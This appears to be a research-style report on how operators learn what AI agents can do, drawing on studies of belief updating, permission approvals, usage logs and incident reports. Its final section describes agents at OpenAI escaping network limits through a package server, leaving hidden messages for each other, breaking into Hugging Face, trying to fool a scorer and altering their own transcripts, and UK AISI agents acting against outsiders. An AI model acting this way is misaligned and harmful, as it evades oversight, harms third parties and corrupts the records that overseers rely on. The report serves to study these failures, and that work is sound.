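People's guesses may improve once they have seen more than one answer. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) gave 240 American adults thirty questions each and what appeared to be a single AI assistant. The questions covered three tasks: spotting grammatical errors, planning a one-day trip and answering questions about pictures. The researchers scripted the assistant to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures, and varied the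 order of the tasks. Participants chose whether to answer each question themselves or leave it to the assistant. They then saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the assistant was to be right next time.

The researchers compared these estimates with Bayes' rule, which says how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. In their version, the answer to question number t should change a belief m by

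(f − m)/(n₀ + t)

where f is 1 if the assistant was right and 0 if it was wrong. The number n₀ is the weight of the person's initial belief, expressed as a number of imagined earlier observations. The researchers worked it out by asking people in advance how they would react to a right or a wrong answer.

Suppose someone starts the grammar task 70% confident, with an n₀ of 5. If the first answer is wrong, her confidence should fall to about 58%. Participants changed their confidence only about half as much as the rule requires, which would leave her at 64%. After ten questions, of which the assistant gets three right, she should be at 43%. If she updates half as much as she should, she finishes at 56%, still believing that the assistant is right more often than not.

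Participants also carried their beliefs about the assistant from one task to the next. Someone who finished a task 10 points more confident in it started the next one about 3 points more confident, or 4 in a simpler analysis. Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That is debatable, since participants thought they were using one system, and a system that is good at one thing is often good at others. But carry-over can mislead people when a system's abilities are uneven, as with the assistant's well-written emails about sales tax.

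By the study's estimates, a 10-point increase in belief in the assistant raised the odds of delegating by about 21%, and a 10-point increase in self-confidence lowered them by about 14%. This suggests that people tend to delegate the work they feel least able to do, which is often the work they are least able to check. The office manager, for instance, is likely to leave programming to the assistant.

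Before seeing any answers, people who scored one point higher on a five-point scale of general trust in automation were about 8 points more confident in the assistant. People who knew more about AI were also more optimistic at the start.

These participants learned the correct answer immediately after every decision. An operator often doesn't find out whether an agent was right until a supplier complains, if she finds out at all. She has months to learn about the agent, while the participants had only thirty questions, but much of her evidence is ambiguous.

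People can misjudge an AI tool's effect even on work they know well. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. According to the abstract reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, the developers completed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools. When AI was allowed, the developers mainly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers estimated afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

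Starting in August 2025, METR tried to repeat the measurement with a larger group and newer tools. In February, METR (2026) reported that the new data were unreliable, mainly because more developers were refusing to join a study that might require them to work without AI. If the people who benefit most stay away, the study will probably underestimate the benefit. Some readers took the update as evidence of an 18% speed-up, which the blog post *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) rightly called a misreading. METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but in a passage quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, it called its data "only very weak evidence for the size of this increase".

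The 19% slowdown therefore describes tools from early 2025 and can't be assumed to hold for current ones. The more relevant finding for operators is that these experts, working on familiar code, were wrong as a group about whether AI had saved or cost them time. Sixteen people is a small sample, though, and the trial measured beliefs about speed, which may be harder to judge than whether a program works.

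The later data also suggest that developers know something about where AI helps. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated a 6% speed-up across all tasks and a 12% speed-up on those that developers had expected to go much faster with AI. Developers made these predictions before they knew whether they could use AI. This evidence is weak because the refusals affect this analysis too, but someone can be right about which tasks suit a tool and wrong about how much it helps.

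### Whether people read what they approve

An operator can learn from an agent's actions only if she pays attention to them. An agent that asks permission before each command gives her many chances to do so. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on how well people use these chances.

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. In manual mode, it shows the user a command and waits for approval. In auto mode, a program called a classifier reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment.

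Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what the testers understood to be a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved.

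The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and that testers stopped 6 that the check allowed. The remaining figures follow by subtraction:

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
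| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring both the check and the tester to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than the check alone. Testers caught about 5% of the 116 commands that the check missed, which is lower than their overall rate. The commands that got past the check were probably harder for people to recognise too. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that a person will catch whatever an automated check misses.

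Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed the same. An office manager who reviews one action a minute would reach 50 prompts within an hour. The decline fits Bainbridge's account of how hard it is to keep watching a display where little happens. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been approving them quickly from the start, in which case fatigue explains only part of the difference.

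Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans from August 14, 2026. The company sells the product and reported the experiment itself. It doesn't say how often the check blocked harmless commands in this experiment, which matters because a check that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones and be useless. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, included a block. The check evidently lets most work through, but we don't know how many of those blocks were mistaken.

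The setting was also artificial. Testers had no code of their own at risk, and a developer connected to her firm's live database might read more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. Users also approve nearly all prompts in real use, although most of those are harmless. The 13.6% rate may not hold in every workplace, but a moderate improvement in attention would not close the gap between 13.6% and 89%.

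The experiment measures attention more than knowledge. A tester who approved a dangerous command might have understood what it would do if she had read it. To find out, the researchers would have had to ask testers to explain the command or say what else the agent could do. Still, inattention helps keep mental models out of date. Even if the assistant had asked before installing software to open the compressed file, the office manager could have clicked "yes" without reading the request and not learned that the assistant could install software.

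People may also stop checking for sensible reasons. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who decides whether to delegate a task and how much effort to put into checking the result. In simplified form, the value of checking is

(chance the AI is wrong) × (chance of spotting the error) × (gain from fixing it) − (effort of checking)

For example, suppose fixing an error is worth 8 units to the worker, and a thorough check, which would find any error, takes effort worth 1 unit to her. If the AI is wrong 35% of the time, checking gains her 0.35 × 8 = 2.8 units on average and is worth the effort. If it is wrong 5% of the time, checking gains her only 0.4 units, so she does better to skip it. Her employer may lose far more from an error than she does, and would want her to check in both cases.

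Huang and colleagues use a mathematical model to show that a small difference in someone's ability to check can produce an abrupt switch between checking and not checking, even if nobody is mistaken about the AI. We can't use the model to estimate how often this happens, but it fits Anthropic's testers, who had little to lose by approving a bad command. Teaching employees more about what agents can do might not be enough to get them to check.

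### What users notice and remember

Interviews and observation can reveal beliefs that a count of approvals leaves out. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) watched 31 people use two commercial agents, OpenAI's Operator and Manus. Most participants used chatbots often, but all were new to agents. In a one-hour session, each participant did two of three tasks: planning a holiday, making slides for a talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development. They thought aloud as they worked.

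Several of them were surprised, in small ways, by what the agents could do. One participant had expected to supply source material for the slides, but the agent did the research itself. Another was surprised that Manus wrote slides in HTML, the code behind web pages. As a result, some users couldn't follow how the finished product was made, and one participant felt left out of the process when Operator did something similar. People also misread what the agents needed from them. When Operator asked one participant to log in to Google Slides, the participant took this as a request to make the slides and complained that the agent was "throwing the job back at me".

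Fourteen of the 31 participants ran into at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent as a suspected bot. Operator generally froze without an error message, and many participants didn't realise anything had gone wrong. Others blamed the website, their own computer or themselves. Even so, average usability scores for each combination of agent and task ranged from about 70 to 91 out of 100, which suggests that users could be satisfied with an agent without understanding what it was doing.

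The study had 31 participants, enough to uncover kinds of misunderstanding but not to estimate how common they are among users in general. Shome and colleagues also chose simple tasks that they knew the agents could do, and OpenAI has since merged Operator into another product. Better interfaces may fix the missing error messages but are less likely to remove the difficulty of overseeing an agent that uses tools its user doesn't know.

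People with more technical knowledge can also misjudge an agent. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) asked 20 computer science undergraduates to do five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own machine. All of the students had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw. After each task, the students rated the agent on scales from 1 to 5.

One task was to write and send an email to a professor. OpenClaw sent it without showing a preview, and all 20 students objected to the missing confirmation. One student had told the agent to send the email but still expected it to stop for a review first. The students' average trust was 3.10 for this task and between 3.80 and 3.95 for the others. Their wish to approve actions in advance averaged 4.65 for this task and 2.85 or less for the others. Most thought the email was adequate or good. Pochampally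 and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", meaning that users regret an action they hadn't authorised even when the agent did it well.

The students knew that the agent could send email, so they misjudged its propensity to act without asking. Another task came closer to surprising them about its capabilities. Asked to plan a two-day schedule, OpenClaw also saved a file to their folder, which surprised 8 of the 20 students. Some may have known that it could write files but not expected it to do so here. The file was harmless, but a user who isn't told about one new file has little reason to think she would be told about others.

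Pochampally and colleagues suggest that students withdrew trust because the email was irreversible and visible to someone else, rather than because the stakes were high. They compare the email with a task of checking which version of an assignment to submit, where trust stayed high despite the greater stakes. But in that task the agent only gave advice, which the student could check before acting, so the two tasks differ in several ways. Everyone also did the tasks in the same order, and another agent might have shown a preview of the email. The study is good evidence that people want different amounts of control over different actions, but it is weaker evidence about why.

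Asking experienced users what has gone wrong may reveal more than observing a single session. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities that discuss agents, and used a language model to find complaints about how agents had carried out delegated work. The model found 6,623 instances in 4,367 posts. The researchers sorted these into 23 kinds of failure, such as ignoring an instruction, claiming to have done something the agent had not done, and getting around a security control. They then surveyed 73 people who used agents often.

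Survey participants first described a time when an agent had let them down. Only 36 gave a specific example that counted as a delegation failure, and their examples covered 14 of the 23 kinds. Each participant then read scenarios for five kinds and said whether the same thing had happened to them. All 23 kinds had happened to at least one person. Excessive flattery or apology had happened to 13 of the 16 people asked about it, though nobody had mentioned it unprompted. How often people recalled a kind of failure unprompted did not correlate with how many recognised it in a scenario. Operators will probably learn more by describing particular failures to their staff than by asking "Has the agent ever done anything odd?"

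Participants also rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. They tended to rate more serious failures as harder to notice, with a rank correlation of −0.61. Getting around a security control was among the failures rated most serious, and 5 of 17 people said it had happened to them. Only 1 of 14 reported an agent exposing private information. These figures are hard to interpret, because someone who never noticed a failure would say it hadn't happened. Participants were also only estimating what people would notice, and Mittal and colleagues did not test those estimates.

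Some of the Reddit complaints concern agents that misdescribed their own tools. One agent said it couldn't send email even though it had a connection to Gmail. The researchers found 204 such instances, about 3% of the total, and survey participants rated this as one of the least serious failures. It is a nuisance for a user who wants an email sent, but it could be worse for an operator deciding what access to allow, because she might ask the agent what it can do and believe the answer.

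The Reddit data can't show how often agents fail, because people choose what to post, much of the material came from coding communities, and the language model missed about a third of the failures that human readers identified. The researchers used the posts to find kinds of failure and the survey to estimate how many people had experienced them. Those estimates are rough because only 14 to 17 people rated each kind.

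The survey suggests that experiencing a failure changes the precautions people take. Participants who had experienced a failure considered it less serious and easier to notice than those who had only imagined one, and they were more willing to delegate again. They were more likely to respond by rewording the agent's instructions or checking its work, while those who had only imagined a failure more often proposed changing the agent's permissions. Rewording the instructions may make a failure less likely, but the agent can still do everything it could do before.

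## Usage records: how much autonomy people grant

Surveys and interviews depend on what people remember and are willing to say. An agent's provider also has records of what people did, such as whether they approved a command, switched approval off or stopped the agent partway through a task. These records cover far more people than researchers could interview, and they come from ordinary work in which people's own files were at risk.

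But a log records an operator's choices without her reasons. Suppose the office manager turns off approval requests in May. She may have read the assistant's transcripts for weeks and found nothing wrong, or she may have got tired of clicking "yes". The provider sees the same setting either way. It also can't see what she checks later outside the product, or what she thinks the assistant could do in a situation that hasn't come up yet.

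### Longer turns and fewer approvals

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used records from late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, through which other companies' software uses its models, but could not reliably group them into sessions. If an agent opens a salary file and then emails someone, the API data may contain two ordinary actions with nothing to link them. Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its own product.

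It measured autonomy in Claude Code by the length of a turn, which runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question, or is interrupted by the user. If the office manager requests a spending table at 9:00 and the assistant stops at 9:04 to ask about a currency, the turn lasts four minutes.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and changed little. Anthropic paid more attention to the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds. That length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It then fell to about 42 minutes, possibly because the number of users doubled and the new users gave the agent different work.

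People also gave agents more autonomy as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, while those with around 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about 10 sessions. Anthropic attributes both increases to users switching from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in.

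These curves may exaggerate how much individuals change. They cover only accounts opened after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to let the agent run from the start. Claude Code also required manual approval by default at the time, and Anthropic acknowledges that some of the rise may come from people configuring the product to match preferences they already had.

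On the public API, people had some involvement in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the calls sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. People therefore seem to be least involved in the work that is hardest to follow. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible, but at that rate the office manager's six agents would take about 77 irreversible actions a day.

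### The argument for a deployment overhang

Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. One of its arguments is that the length of the longest turns increased smoothly. If better models were the only cause, the length should have jumped with each release. It didn't, so users were probably also giving existing models longer jobs.

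This argument is suggestive at best, because Anthropic plotted a seven-day average, which blurs sudden changes, and people may take weeks to try a new model on harder work. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* did find a jump in the engineering-analytics firm's own Claude Code data from spring 2026. The 99.9th percentile stayed between about 70 and 100 minutes with the model Opus 4.6, rose above 150 when users first adopted Opus 4.7, and then settled near 90.

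Anthropic also cites data from its own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Giving the agent more freedom evidently didn't ruin the results. But the same figures would appear if the models had improved and people had given them only as much extra freedom as the improvement justified. Demonstrating an overhang would require evidence that people could have safely given the agent more freedom than they did.

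Readers often compare these records with METR's estimates of what agents can do, but METR measures how difficult a task is, in human working time, while Anthropic measures how long the agent runs. METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, half of the time, tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, which is about seven times as long as a 42-minute turn. If an agent works ten times as fast as a person, though, it finishes a five-hour task in 30 minutes, and a 42-minute turn contains seven hours of human work, so the gap disappears. Anthropic writes that the two numbers are not directly comparable, and adds in a footnote that it doesn't attempt to reason across them.

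METR's tasks also had no real consequences, and the 95% confidence interval for its estimate ran from under two hours to over twenty. Even with an exact estimate, an operator might refuse to leave an agent alone with a job it would fail half the time.

Newer figures have the same problem. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions for *SWE-chat* from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes, which the researchers contrast with a more recent METR estimate of 12 hours. Even that estimate may be out of date, since METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements can lag behind releases or skip some models.

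| Source | Median turn | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, to early 2026 | 45 seconds | about 42 minutes |
| Jellyfish Research, spring 2026 | 1 minute | 94 minutes |
| Baumann and colleagues, to September 2026 | 20 seconds | 55 minutes |

The differences partly reflect who the users were and how each group counted. Jellyfish Research included idle time. It found one agent that had run for over three hours because it was waiting for automated software checks to finish, though nobody had trusted it with three hours of difficult work.

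A fairer comparison would express both sides in human working time. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) did this for what people request in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, using records from Codex, OpenAI's agent. They had a model estimate how long an experienced person would need for each request in a small sample of individual accounts. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share of users who made at least one request estimated at eight hours or more rose from 2.1% to 25.6%. By this measure, people are catching up with the models quickly. But one such request is enough to count a user, and the figure doesn't show whether the agent completed the work or how closely the user watched it.

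The same study contains better evidence for an overhang than the METR comparison, because it shows different groups using the same product very differently. In one week in June 2026, about two-thirds of users outside OpenAI never ran two Codex turns at once. Within OpenAI, only 10.7% of users never did, and 28.6% ran five or more at once at some point. The median OpenAI employee had Codex working for 2.5 hours in a day, while those at the 99th percentile had it do about 71 hours of work, the equivalent of three agents running around the clock. Johnston and colleagues argue that if use depended only on what the model could do, it would be similar wherever the model was available.

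Some of this difference probably comes from knowledge of what agents can do. OpenAI's employees know the models well and share what they learn. In functions such as legal and recruiting, Codex's share of the staff's AI output rose from about 20% to 75% within a month, during a company effort that included training sessions. But the employees also face no usage limits, and their employer wants them to use the product. A firm that uses agents less may know well what they can do but lack money or people to review the work.

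An overhang across all users is also weak evidence about any one of them. The typical operator may give her agent too little freedom while a minority switch off every check without knowing what their agents can reach. The office manager could do both, by drafting every supplier email herself and letting the code runner execute anything.

### Who decides how the work gets done

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) bears more directly on what people know about their agents' work. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by roughly 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or the agent. Planning decisions were about what to do, which approach to take and what would count as finished. Execution decisions included which files to change and which commands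 to run.

On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Each prompt led to about 10 actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. When the agent made most of the planning decisions as well, the average rose to about 16.

Capability surprises are likely to come from the 80% of execution decisions that users leave to the agent, such as the office assistant's choice to install software so it could open a compressed file.

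Users who knew the subject got better results. The model rated each user's expertise at the specific task, so an accountant who had never programmed could count as an expert if she told the agent exactly which reconciliation rules to enforce. A session counted as a "verified success" only if there was firm evidence, such as passing tests or saved changes to the code. Novices reached this standard in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Working in software made less difference. Among sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%.

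Anthropic compared sessions of the same kind, estimated value and month, which rules out some other explanations. But the model rated both expertise and success from the same transcript, and one sign of expertise was whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user. A smooth session may therefore have made its user look more expert.

The accountant's knowledge lets her check whether the accounts balance, but not what else the agent did to balance them. The success measure wouldn't show this either, because an agent can pass every test and still have read files it had no need to open. Experts also have more to keep track of, because each of their prompts sets off about 12 actions, compared with 5 for novices.

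Most people read the agent's own summary instead. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied these summaries in 5,851 sessions with 355,942 tool calls, or about 61 per session. The summaries mention about one action in eleven, which would be five or six of the 61, according to Pipeline Mag's AI-generated article *The Coding Agent's Self-Report Covers One Action in Eleven* (2026). Leaving out routine file searches is sensible. The summaries also drifted back towards the original plan, most strongly in the sessions where the agent had abandoned it, which is more worrying. The researchers do not call the summaries false, because their own validation check failed.

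Developers sometimes also hand the agent some of the work of understanding and validating code, according to an analysis of 11,579 sessions with the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot cited in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026). This saves time, but the developers then learn about the agent's work mainly from the agent.

### What people approve and what they switch off

When Anthropic made auto mode the default in August 2026, it also reported that users had approved 97% of permission prompts. By contrast, they had rejected 39% of plans, the descriptions of intended work that Claude Code can present before starting.

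Since most prompts are harmless, a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people weren't reading. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers is better evidence of inattention. The contrast with plans is informative, though it has more than one explanation. Users can object to a plan because it is written in ordinary language, and they have a reason to because it concerns what they want. A shell command, an instruction typed directly to the computer, may mean nothing to them.

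Many people had stopped seeing some or all of the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses them, and 62% of users had at some time used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves certain shell commands in advance. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% had rules for programs such as Python, which it considers essentially equivalent to allowing any command.

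These rules are good evidence that some users don't know how much they have allowed. A user who approves "python" in advance may think she has allowed one program, but that program runs whatever code the agent writes, so she has allowed almost anything her account can do. The log doesn't show how many people understood this when they wrote the rule.

Anthropic also compared the harm under manual approval and auto mode. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session for severity and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm meant something like deleting rows from a live database. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode.

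Anthropic takes this as evidence that auto mode leads to fewer harmful actions, but the percentages cover only flagged sessions. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, and the system flagged 100 of the manual ones and 300 of the automatic ones. The manual sessions would include about six cases of serious harm and the automatic ones about seven, so auto mode would be slightly worse. Anthropic doesn't report how often it flagged sessions in each mode. Users also chose their own modes, and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. Serious unrequested harm did occur in sessions where a person had been approving the agent's actions.

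### Earned trust or habit

People might loosen their control because they have learned what their agents do well, or because approving has become a habit. The main evidence for the first explanation is that experienced users interrupt their agents more often, which suggests they are still watching. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. This is weaker evidence of inattention than it seems, because most turns end within a minute.

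A more serious problem is that someone who has switched off prompts can object only by interrupting. Suppose a user in manual mode sees three prompts per turn and refuses 3% of them. She refuses at least one in about 9% of turns (1 − 0.97³ ≈ 0.09). An experienced user who interrupts 9% of turns may therefore be objecting no more often than she did as a beginner.

In Anthropic's data, the most common reason for interrupting an agent was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. 65% said they stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, but only 34% said they did so because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. People seem mostly to watch whether the job is going the way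 they want, though some of the developers may never have faced a risky command.

Independent logs are consistent with these findings. Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted 3.5–5.2% of Claude Code turns, with no clear change over the months, but corrected or rejected the agent's work, or reported a failure, after about 46% of prompts. Anthropic had found that the agent asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, but in these logs it stopped to ask in only about 3% of turns, so an operator can't count on being asked. The developers chose to share their logs, and *AgentLogs* (2026), which introduces a larger collection of agent records, argues that such recruitment favours sessions that turned out well.

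The survey by Wu and colleagues also contains some of the best evidence for habit. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Among the rest, 67% did, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy tended to scrutinise approvals less, and the survey found no sign that they compensated with other safeguards. Those who had heard of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to approve without close review (70%, against 43% of those who hadn't). This may be because heavy users both hear more and approve more, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents.

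Wu and colleagues found that differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in autonomy, while differences between activities, such as testing and planning, explained only 2.1%. This looks like temperament or habit, because trust based on learning what an agent does well might be expected to vary more by task. But such trust could still account for some of the remaining 70%, if developers had each learned different things about their own agents.

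Some declines in care may have causes other than agents. In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) followed 669 developers before and after they began working with agents. Their code reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but so did those of 228 developers in projects without agent activity. The developers working with agents also tested slightly more. However, Awan studied code review, and Wu's survey suggests that care in reviewing code doesn't carry over to approving actions.

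Both readings are probably right about different things. People reject plans and correct results often enough to learn how well an agent does their usual work, so trust based on that experience is partly earned. But they pay much less attention to individual commands, even though those contain most of the evidence about what else the agent can do. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. The practitioners understood agents mainly through what they could see and review, and were unclear about what agents did behind the scenes. The researchers advise designers of permission systems not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because people may approve out of fatigue.

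An operator who approved an agent's actions out of habit could still read the transcripts afterward. Few seem to do so routinely, since only 20% of the developers in Wu's survey reported logging or auditing their agents' actions.

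## Incident reports: tools used in ways nobody had explored

After a serious incident, an organisation usually reviews all its records. Several did so in the summer of 2026 and published the results, including what they had thought a tool was for, what agents did with it, and how long it took anyone to notice. Their business is building or testing AI models, and they employ security staff, so an ordinary firm would probably have noticed later, if at all.

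### OpenAI's package server

Programs depend on packages, bundles of ready-made code that programmers usually download from public sites. OpenAI's agents needed packages during training and testing, but OpenAI didn't want to give them all open access to the internet. Instead, it ran a package server inside its research network, using a product called Artifactory, and had the agents download from there. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, many agents shared one set of credentials for the server. These credentials also let them leave files there, where other agents could find them.

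On May 8, 2026, a training task required an agent to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which the agent couldn't reach. OpenAI hadn't meant the task to be impossible. The agent kept looking for another way to get the files and tried to reach the internet through the package server. The attempt failed, but it left a file on the server. Four days later, another agent lacked a protein database that its task required. It reasoned that an agent working elsewhere might have a copy, and saved a note on the server asking for one. On May 13, other agents began to find such notes and add their own.

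By May 26, agents had reached the internet through the server, partly because of information in these notes. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access.

On June 26, agents gained administrator rights over the server while taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged a scan of the research network. Responders traced the scan to the test and found that the agents were using the server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A network scan may have looked normal in a test that asks agents to break into software.

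The agents' activity overloaded the server, which failed late on July 4. Responders then found an administrator account that nobody at OpenAI had authorised. They took the server offline, replaced it with a clean one, removed the shared credentials from new runs and blocked the flaw that had allowed the break-in. OpenAI resumed its tests on July 7.

These repairs dealt with the break-in but not with the agents' habit of leaving each other messages. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incident detection and response didn't yet know that the board existed or why it mattered. On July 8, agents started a new board on the clean server by writing messages as folder names. OpenAI had trained their model while the earlier board was in use, so the model may have learned the habit before the test began.

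The agents also got back onto the internet by exploiting another flaw that nobody had known about. Between July 10 and 13, they used credentials left exposed online to break into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They went from running code on one part of its systems to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under thirteen hours.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the attack had affected its own data. On July 19, an alert about unusual activity on the package server led OpenAI's responders to a collection of files that the agents had stored elsewhere. On July 20, they found Hugging Face credentials among those files and realised that their own agents were probably the attackers.

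That was about eight weeks after a team first saw the message board, and 23 days after the on-call staff learned of it. Each group had seen part of what was happening. The signs were a strange way of passing notes in May, a network scan in June, and a server failure in July. Any of them could have looked like a minor technical problem to someone who didn't know about the others.

### What the agents were trying to do

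Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing the July events. OpenAI had intended every agent to work alone, but in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the researchers estimate that about 1,200 agents used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. They estimate that about 700 of those agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

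A person reading one message a minute would need about 146 eight-hour days to read them all. The researchers delegated most of the reading to AI agents, using about $400,000 in computing credit from OpenAI. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR reports that the reading agents made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about, so METR's account may be too charitable to the attackers.

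Impossible tasks played a large part in July, as they had in May. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer they worked. They may have looked for other routes because the tasks were hard, but longer runs also gave them more time to come across the board.

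A false belief about the test explains much of the agents' other behavior. They had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check their transcripts for cheating, but OpenAI ran no such check. Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers without doing the tasks, and METR believes they could have submitted those answers for full marks. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI describes the attack as a search for solutions.

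If METR is right, OpenAI couldn't have predicted the attack even with a complete list of what the package server could do, because the agents' reason for using the server that way was based on a mistake about the test. The list would still have shown that supposedly isolated agents could leave each other messages.

The same false belief led some agents to tamper with their records. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined, in which an agent had made the record show something other than what it had run. The cases it found were small, obvious trials. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding. Most operators have no better evidence than the transcript, so it matters whether the agent can alter the record.

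### The same model in another harness

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure while attempting ExploitGym. It ran the test with the simple instructions it uses for research models, and also with the harness and instructions from its products. The rate could be more than 100 times lower with the product setup. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary. It identifies the product harness as ChatGPT's in one passage and Codex's in another.

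A fall this large is good evidence that a result from one harness may be a poor guide to how the same model will tend to behave in another. But the comparison changed the harness and the instructions together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. The wording "can drop" suggests that the fall was smaller in some conditions.

A 100-fold drop in propensity does not mean that the model has lost the ability. A later change to the instructions could bring the behaviour back.

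The number of runs matters too. If 5% of runs would compromise infrastructure in the research harness, a batch of 20,000 would include 1,000 such runs, and a 100-fold reduction would still leave 10. Even one may be enough when agents can share what they find. One agent started the main message board in July, and 53 agents had posted on it within three hours.

### The UK institute's internet connection

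The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, deliberately gave its agents internet access, whereas OpenAI's agents had to find a way online. AISI did this so that its agents could download tools, and because a human attacker would have internet access. In July 2026, it was comparing two simulated computer networks in which an agent had to complete a hacking challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. It ran seven models a total of 122 times. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, programs that block dangerous hacking activity, to measure the models' full ability.

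An open connection that lets an agent download a tool also lets it open an account, post a comment or send someone a file. Between July 25 and 28, agents used their connection in these ways against people and organisations that had nothing to do with the test. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs.

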